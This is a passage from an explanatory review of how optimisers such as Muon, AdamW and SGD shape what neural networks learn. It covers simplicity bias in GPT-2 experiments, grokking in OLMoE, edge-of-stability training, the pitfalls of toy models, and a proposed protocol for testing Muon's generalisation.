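Developers have since trained models with around a trillion parameters using Muon. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but we can't tell from a single training run how a tuned AdamW would have done. The toy models correctly predicted that Muon could outperform Adam, but they don't predict by how much. A speed-up of about 1.4 times at around a billion parameters seems a better estimate than 2 times, because it comes from the more careful comparisons.

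### Does Muon lose simplicity bias in a language model?

The theory of deep linear networks predicts that Muon learns weak components alongside strong ones. In a language model, that could mean memorising individual passages before learning the patterns they share. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Yuxing Liu, Jianyu Wang and Tong Zhang, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 models with about 123 million parameters.

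The researchers mixed ordinary web text with passages whose tokens they had put in random order. Shuffling keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, so a model can complete a shuffled passage only by memorising it. About half the passages in the 40-million-token training set were shuffled. The researchers tried four learning rates for each optimiser and kept the one with the best accuracy on ordinary text. They then gave each model 128 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next eight exactly.

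| Optimiser | Ordinary passages reproduced | Shuffled passages reproduced | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

All three optimisers learned ordinary text well before shuffled text, so all of them kept some preference for regular patterns. But Muon began to memorise shuffled passages earlier than the other two.

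The optimisers finished at very different losses, but a difference in speed alone is unlikely to explain the results. If Muon had just learned the same things faster, it should have been ahead on both kinds of text, but it was behind on ordinary text. SGD reproduced the most ordinary passages despite having by far the highest loss. This is good evidence that the optimisers differ in what they learn as well as in how fast they learn it.

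The evidence that Muon learned the patterns of language less well is weaker. The test passages came from the training set, so even the result for ordinary text partly measures memorisation. A better test would compare the models on new text at equal training loss.

Yuxing Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on 8 billion tokens of ordinary text, once with AdamW and once with Muon. The Muon model reached a lower validation loss (2.974 compared with 3.010). It also had lower losses on instructions, mathematics and code before any training on those tasks. On mathematics, its loss was 3.200, compared with 3.510 for the AdamW model.

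They then fine-tuned each model with the optimiser that had trained it, and compared how well the models learned each new task and how much they forgot of the original text. Muon kept a clear lead on instructions and a slight one on code, but fell slightly behind on mathematics. The researchers suggest that Muon memorised the small fine-tuning sets before it learned the patterns in them. That explanation fits the theory, but they did not measure memorisation during fine-tuning. The Muon model also started with a lower loss on mathematics, so it may have had less room to improve.

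Another result supports the more general idea that an optimiser's norm shapes the network. The max norm, which underlies sign descent, limits how much a layer's largest output can change, relative to the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. Yuxing Liu and colleagues argue that optimisers based on this norm should therefore favour sparse inputs, with a few large values and many small ones. Muon's spectral norm uses the inputs' Euclidean length instead, so Muon should not favour sparse inputs.

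One study tested five optimisers, including two built for the study from other norms. Layer inputs were consistently sparser with optimisers whose norm uses the sum of absolute values. This prediction held in a real language model, although the argument behind it is informal and the runs lasted only 4,000 steps.

Stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, measures how evenly the singular values are spread. The weight matrices had an average stable rank of 115 with Muon and 66 with AdamW. As in modular addition, Muon's update rule tends to produce this difference whatever the network learns.

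The only larger model in the study, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, had been pretrained with AdamW. It lost less of its earlier knowledge when fine-tuned with AdamW than with Muon. That result concerns a change of optimiser between pretraining and fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether pretraining with Muon weakens simplicity bias at that size.

### The order of learning

Language models acquire abilities in a fairly regular order. Emmy Liu, Kaiser Sun and colleagues call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points during the first trillion tokens of training.

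Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, the researchers recorded when its accuracy on each task first exceeded 80 per cent, then compared the order of the tasks across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the 45 pairs of models, with an average of 0.81. The models learned copying early, followed by changes of case, grammatical forms, translation, and a long tail of harder tasks.

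A task built from two others emerged no earlier than either of them in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3. If the order were random, the combined task would emerge last only a third of the time.

Ties make both results look somewhat stronger than they are. The researchers ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last, so a combined task that no model learned counts as following its components and also raises the correlation between models.

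The choice of threshold matters even more. The correlations dropped substantially when the researchers used a given fraction of each model's own best accuracy instead of a fixed threshold. They argue that a fixed threshold better captures when a skill starts to work. But it also reflects task difficulty, since all models take longer to reach 80 per cent on a hard task.

Small transformers learn to use single symbols, then pairs, then triples. Emmy Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Michaelov and colleagues (2025) that language models likewise learn the statistics of short runs of words before those of longer ones. This is the closest match between a toy model and a large one on the order of learning, because both findings concern the same kind of statistic.

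The resemblance to deep linear networks is much looser. Testing that theory would require measuring the strength of each skill in the training text and using it to predict when the skill emerges. The developers also trained these models with Adam or AdamW, and in the simplest linear networks sign descent does not learn the strongest modes first. The order in language models may instead come from how often a skill is useful in the text, or from some skills depending on others. This order is therefore not good evidence that large models have gradient descent's simplicity bias.

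### Grokking in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) reported grokking in the pretraining of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used saved checkpoints to track the loss on groups of training examples and compared it with the model's benchmark performance. Performance kept improving after the loss on the related training examples had levelled off, and this happened at different times for different groups.

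OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Researchers found that examples at first took separate routes through the experts and later shared more of their routes. This suggests that the model's internal organisation kept changing while the loss on those examples stayed flat, much as features do in a network trained on modular addition.

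However, the training conditions were very different. A network that groks modular addition is trained on the same few thousand pairs repeatedly, so its late improvement has to come from further training on pairs it already gets right. OLMoE went through its data essentially once. After its loss on one group of examples levelled off, it kept learning from other text, which could improve its benchmark scores without any delayed change in how it handled the first group.

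A flat loss in a language model also doesn't mean the model has fitted the examples perfectly, since the loss usually levels off well above zero. The benchmarks are different tasks from next-word prediction, whereas the test pairs in modular addition come from the same table as the training pairs.

Experiments could test whether the cause is the same. On modular addition, stronger weight decay shortens the delay, and continuing to train on too few pairs makes a network return to memorising. Researchers could look for the same effects by varying weight decay in pretraining or by continuing training on a small fixed subset of the data. They cannot make these changes by only analysing existing checkpoints, so for now the OLMoE evidence is limited to a similar-looking curve and some suggestive internal changes.

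## How can a toy model mislead, and what guards against it?

OLMoE's training curves resemble those of a small network that groks, but the cause may be different. Small models can also mislead when an assumption made to simplify the mathematics produces the result by itself, or when an experiment favours one of the optimisers it compares. Most of these faults have a remedy, usually one more experiment.

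### Starting weights that already know the answer

The exact solutions for deep linear networks and linear attention assume that the weights start aligned with the task. This assumption matters more for spectral descent than for gradient flow. Dragutinović and colleagues give the growth rates for a linear attention head that starts with a small component $z$ along every input direction. Under gradient flow, the component along a direction of variance $\lambda$ roughly follows $dz/dt = \lambda^2 z^2$. Under spectral descent, every component grows at a rate of one.

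Suppose two directions have variances 8 and 1, and both components start at 0.01. When gradient flow has raised the first component to 0.1, the second has only reached 0.0101, so the head points nearly along the first direction. Spectral descent raises both components to 0.1 together, so the head points halfway between the two directions. A theorem that assumes alignment therefore assumes a structure that spectral descent would not develop by itself.

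The remedy is to repeat the calculation as a simulation that starts from small random weights. In the simulations by Dragutinović and colleagues, the main conclusion still holds, but the exact finishing times may differ.

### Steps that are not infinitely small

Gradient flow can follow a loss surface however steeply it curves, but gradient descent can't. On a quadratic loss with curvature $a$, each gradient descent step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1-\eta a$, so the error grows once $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$. With a curvature of 20, for example, a step size of 0.09 multiplies the error by −0.8, and a step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2.

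Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained real networks using all the training data at every step and measured their sharpness, meaning the largest curvature in any direction. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that value.

In one run, researchers trained a small tanh network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the most curved direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss still continued to fall, though unevenly, and training did not diverge. In another run, the researchers cut the step size partway through training, and the sharpness immediately started to rise again because the larger step size had been holding it down.

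Using smaller steps is rarely practical. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of VGG, a standard image network, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 to stay stable at that peak. Cohen and colleagues call step sizes that small completely unreasonable for standard networks on CIFAR-10.

Finite steps can also change where training ends in a toy model. In the lazy example from the deep linear network, a mode of strength 3 started with weights $a = 10$ and $b = 0.0001$, and gradient flow fitted it while barely changing $a$. The sharpness at that fit is $a^2+b^2$, or about 100. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.025 cannot settle where the sharpness is above 80. The error grows from 3 to about 17 in six steps, then shrinks, and training ends near $a = 7.08$ and $b = 0.42$. Because $a$ has changed by almost 30 per cent, training is less lazy than gradient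 flow predicts.

This run ends with a sharpness of about 50, well below the limit of $2/\eta$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that such gaps are common in simple models, including matrix factorisation and two-layer networks, while deep networks end just below the limit. They constructed a simple function on which training also ends close to the limit, and analysed why. Cohen and colleagues also found that sharpness rises less in shallow networks and on easy tasks. Toy models are often shallow and their tasks easy, so the problem tends not to appear in them.

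With SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although the step size and batch size still affect it. A direct check is to halve the step size, double the number of steps and see whether the solution changes. Simon and colleagues describe recent theoretical work that adds a curvature penalty to gradient flow. For several optimisers, the corrected flow closely follows the whole training path of realistic networks, provided each step uses all the data.

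### Limits that a real run never reaches

Many theorems describe the end of infinitely long training, and many also let weight decay or the starting weights shrink to zero. The order in which one takes these limits can decide the result. The three-weight model of grokking shows how. After it has fitted its training example, its output on the new input (2, 1, 0) is

$$3 + 3e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and the correct output is 3. If $t$ goes to infinity first, the output is correct for any weight decay, however small. If $\lambda$ goes to zero first, the output stays at 6 forever. A real run has some finite value of $\lambda t$. At 0.1 the output is 5.7, and at 5 it is 3.02. A study of late training should therefore report this product for its own runs and for the large runs it wants to explain.

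Networks trained on modular addition also make many more passes over their data than OLMoE does, which creates a similar problem. Memorising an example helps only if the example appears again. Researchers can test whether repetition matters by fixing the number of training steps and varying the number of different examples, from a small repeated set to a fresh batch at every step. If two optimisers differ only when examples repeat, the difference is probably more relevant to fine-tuning on a small dataset than to pretraining. The plateaus on Markov chains don't depend on repetition, since every training sequence was new.

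### Effects that the experimenter creates

Miller and colleagues lengthened the delay in generalisation by attaching random bits to the inputs, so the network had to learn to ignore those bits. They used six arithmetic tasks modulo 7 and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The delay grew roughly exponentially as they raised the number of random bits from 10 to 40.

Researchers produced grokking in linear regression, but only with a contrived set-up. The model had two training points and four input features, only one of them useful. Its starting weights were 0.0005 on the useful feature and 0.9 on each of the others. Without weight decay, the delay in generalisation did not appear. These results show what is sufficient to cause grokking, but not that it happens in ordinary training. The same applies to the late generalisation that other researchers produced on MNIST by enlarging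 the starting weights.

The choice of measure can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose an answer counts as correct when it is within 0.1 of the target, and the typical error starts at 6.4 and halves every 100 steps throughout training. If the errors follow a normal distribution, accuracy stays below 10 per cent for the first 300 steps, then climbs from 20 to 95 per cent between steps 400 and 700.

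In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) exactly solved the training of a linear network that learns to imitate another one. They concluded that a sharp rise in accuracy can come from the way accuracy is measured, without any change from memorising to understanding. An easy safeguard is to plot the loss next to the accuracy. A more demanding one is to repeat the experiment with standard starting weights and an ordinary encoding of the inputs, and to report how quickly the effect fades.

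### Optimisers tuned unequally

If the constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator is much larger than $\sqrt{v_t}$, the denominator hardly changes and Adam turns into SGD with momentum. Choi and colleagues argued in 2019 that a fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum, and that published rankings of optimisers depend heavily on which settings researchers searched. Muon's lead over AdamW similarly shrank in later language-model experiments with better tuning.

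Adam behaves much like sign descent with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and much like SGD with $\epsilon = 1$, so "the inductive bias of Adam" means little without the settings.

The experiment with digits and bright pixels is one of the better-controlled comparisons, since Dragutinović and colleagues chose the best of several learning rates for each optimiser. But they kept the rate for Muon's matrices at 80 times the rate for the parameters that Adam trained, so they didn't tune the two rates independently. They also list a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon's matrices and none for SGD. Weight decay could itself change how much the network relies on the pixel, and running SGD with the same range of weight decays would settle this. The tuning was even less equal in the counting task, where only SGD had a separate learning rate for each layer.

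### Curves that match for the wrong reason

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a deliberately absurd theory of grokking, based on how many of a network's weights are prime numbers after rounding. This count closely followed test accuracy during training. It also tracked double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger. Despite these matches, prime weights are not a plausible cause of generalisation.

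Real explanations can fail in the same way, as the slingshot account of grokking did once researchers corrected the arithmetic. Researchers can test such an explanation by changing the proposed cause while holding everything else fixed.

### Are these phenomena worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis don't matter much in practice. Ordinary regularisation usually removes double descent. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small one that would train equally well alone, but nobody has found a practical way to identify the small network before training. When they wrote, attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, and researchers had produced it outside small algorithmic datasets by greatly enlarging the starting weights.

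These topics still attract a lot of work. At NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, 149 accepted papers named at least one of the three.

They want researchers to keep studying these phenomena, but as tests of broad theories. Double descent, for instance, challenged the general belief that a model gets worse once it is too complex for its data. By contrast, they argue, a hypothesis built to explain one curve may be true and still teach us nothing about other networks. They recommend that researchers register predictions before running experiments, publish negative results, and compare rival explanations directly.

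The argument is persuasive for the delay in grokking, which seems rare outside small datasets. It applies less to modular addition as a testbed, because researchers can read the algorithm from a network's weights whether or not the network learned it late. The argument also relies on judging in advance which theories will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that such judgements are noisy but think they are better than chance. Yet their own list of benefits includes one that few people would have predicted, the discovery of the numerical fault in the softmax, which Prieto and colleagues made while studying grokking without weight decay.

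Simon and colleagues defend simple models more strongly. They argue that a theory can be useful without covering the whole system, in reply to the objection that solvable models are too primitive to explain a language model. Their main example of such a "local" theory is the set of rules for scaling the learning rate. They also spell out an assumption that many theorists make implicitly, the Discretization Hypothesis, which treats a real network as an approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. If this is right, it makes sense to study the infinite limit. They say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis.

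The forum post *Quick Paper Review* argues that Simon and colleagues make a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer says the field has mostly explained facts that were already known. The reviewer considers learning-rate scaling the notable exception, but adds that one can derive those rules by experiment or from a simple toy model. The reviewer also says that deep learning engineers report little use for the academic theory, though this is weak evidence because it rests on private conversations.

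One commenter on the post suggests that if good theories of learning explain so little about language models, the missing part may be the structure of the data. The reviewer replies that generalisation depends on the training procedure as well as the data, and that nobody has shown a theory of data would do better.

The reviewer also says that toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, led to methods that at least one leading AI company uses. Both sides therefore accept that a simple model can produce a useful idea, and their dispute is mainly about elaborate mathematics. Experiments on a given large model are still needed to tell whether the idea applies to it.

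### Moving towards the real model in small steps

Ziming Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026) proposes organising toy-model experiments by whether the network and the data are each simple or complex. Proving a theorem usually requires both to be simple, but researchers can also train a full-sized network on a simple artificial task, or fit a simple network to real data.

Liu accepts the common criticism that a result may fail to carry over from a toy model to a real one, or may carry over for a different reason. Liu proposes building a series of models between the two, changing one feature at a time. If the toy model and the real one behave differently, the behaviour must change at some step in the series, and finding that step shows which feature matters.

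In one of Liu's examples, a student used a small network and two-dimensional data to reproduce an effect seen in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) on CIFAR-10. It was unclear whether the mechanism was the same, and the toy model's measure did not work in the real one. Liu suggested keeping the full network and reducing the data to ten images, one for each class, which separates the effect of the network from the effect of the data.

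The counting experiment already contains part of such a path, since each of three changes, made alone, removed SGD's advantage over Muon. But changes along a path can cancel or reinforce each other, so an important step is worth repeating in a different order.

### A protocol for one claim

We can test the claim that Muon learns less shared structure than SGD by checking whether, at the same training loss, a network trained with Muon does worse on new combinations of familiar parts than one trained with SGD.

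The linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output is a good place to start because it can be trained without batch noise, which may have affected the original result. Training covers 14 of the 49 pairs, each with four symbols, so there are only 56 different examples and every step can use them all.

Each optimiser gets the same number of tuning trials and the same range of weight decays and starting scales. The range of learning rates is wide enough that the best one isn't at the edge. If one optimiser has a separate learning rate for each layer, they all do. The researchers choose the settings that reach a fixed training loss in the fewest steps, without looking at the 35 unseen pairs. They also publish the results for every other setting that reached that loss, in case the choice matters.

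The researchers then run every optimiser with the chosen settings on 20 new seeds, using the same starting weights for each optimiser. They compare accuracy on the unseen pairs at several levels of training loss and at the end of training, so that they don't mistake a brief success for a lasting one.

Two hybrid optimisers show whether orthogonalisation is the cause. One combines Muon's direction with SGD's step length, and the other combines SGD's direction with Muon's step length. As a negative control, another version of the task gives every pair its own unrelated mapping, so no optimiser should do better than chance on unseen pairs.

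Muon's updates raise the rank of the hidden layer whatever the network learns, so a higher rank alone is not evidence that the network failed to learn the shared mapping. A better test is to keep only the layer's four strongest directions and check whether the network then answers the unseen pairs correctly. If it does, it had learned the shared mapping and added noise to it.

If the proposed mechanism is right, Muon should also need more training pairs than gradient descent before it generalises. Under gradient descent, a part of the network that serves $P$ pairs grows at a rate proportional to $P$ in some layers and $\sqrt{P}$ in others, whereas under spectral descent the rate does not depend on $P$. Researchers can test this by adding pairs gradually and recording when each optimiser first succeeds.

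The next experiments move towards a language model. Each row of the table keeps the earlier changes unless it replaces the task.

| Change | Question |
|---|---|
| Exact spectral descent becomes Muon, with momentum and five Newton–Schulz rounds | Does the simplified optimiser mislead? |
| Full batches become small random ones | Does noise create or hide the gap? |
| ReLU units go between the layers | Does the gap need a linear network? |
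| Cross-entropy replaces squared error | Does the gap depend on the loss? |
| A small transformer learns to count round a cycle, first without and then with normalisation and multilayer perceptrons | Does the gap depend on the architecture? |
| The transformer learns ordinary text that contains an invented grammatical rule, with some combinations held out | Does the gap appear when the shared structure is a small part of the data? |
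| The transformer learns ordinary text, and the test uses rare combinations of common words and constructions | Does the gap occur without planted structure? |

The experiments on text should use small batches, because SGD can then reach a loss similar to Adam's. Dragutinović and colleagues raise the objection that their own tasks artificially hide part of the data, and reply that nobody can be sure the training text of language models has no such gaps. The planted rule also addresses this objection, and the last two rows would test how much those gaps matter.

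The researchers should decide before the first run what would refute the claim. If accuracy on unseen pairs varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 20 seeds per optimiser give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 points either side of the measured difference. A reasonable rule is to require an SGD advantage of at least 10 points. If the whole interval lies below 10 points in the first, linear experiment, the claim fails in the setting where the theory supports it best. If the gap is clear there but falls below 10 points with cross-entropy loss, the claim may be true of linear networks but does not extend to language models, which train with that loss.

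A result counts against the claim only if at least one optimiser generalises. In the counting task with cross-entropy, both SGD and Muon failed on the unseen skip, so the test could not distinguish them. The next step is to add more skips to the training data until one of them succeeds.
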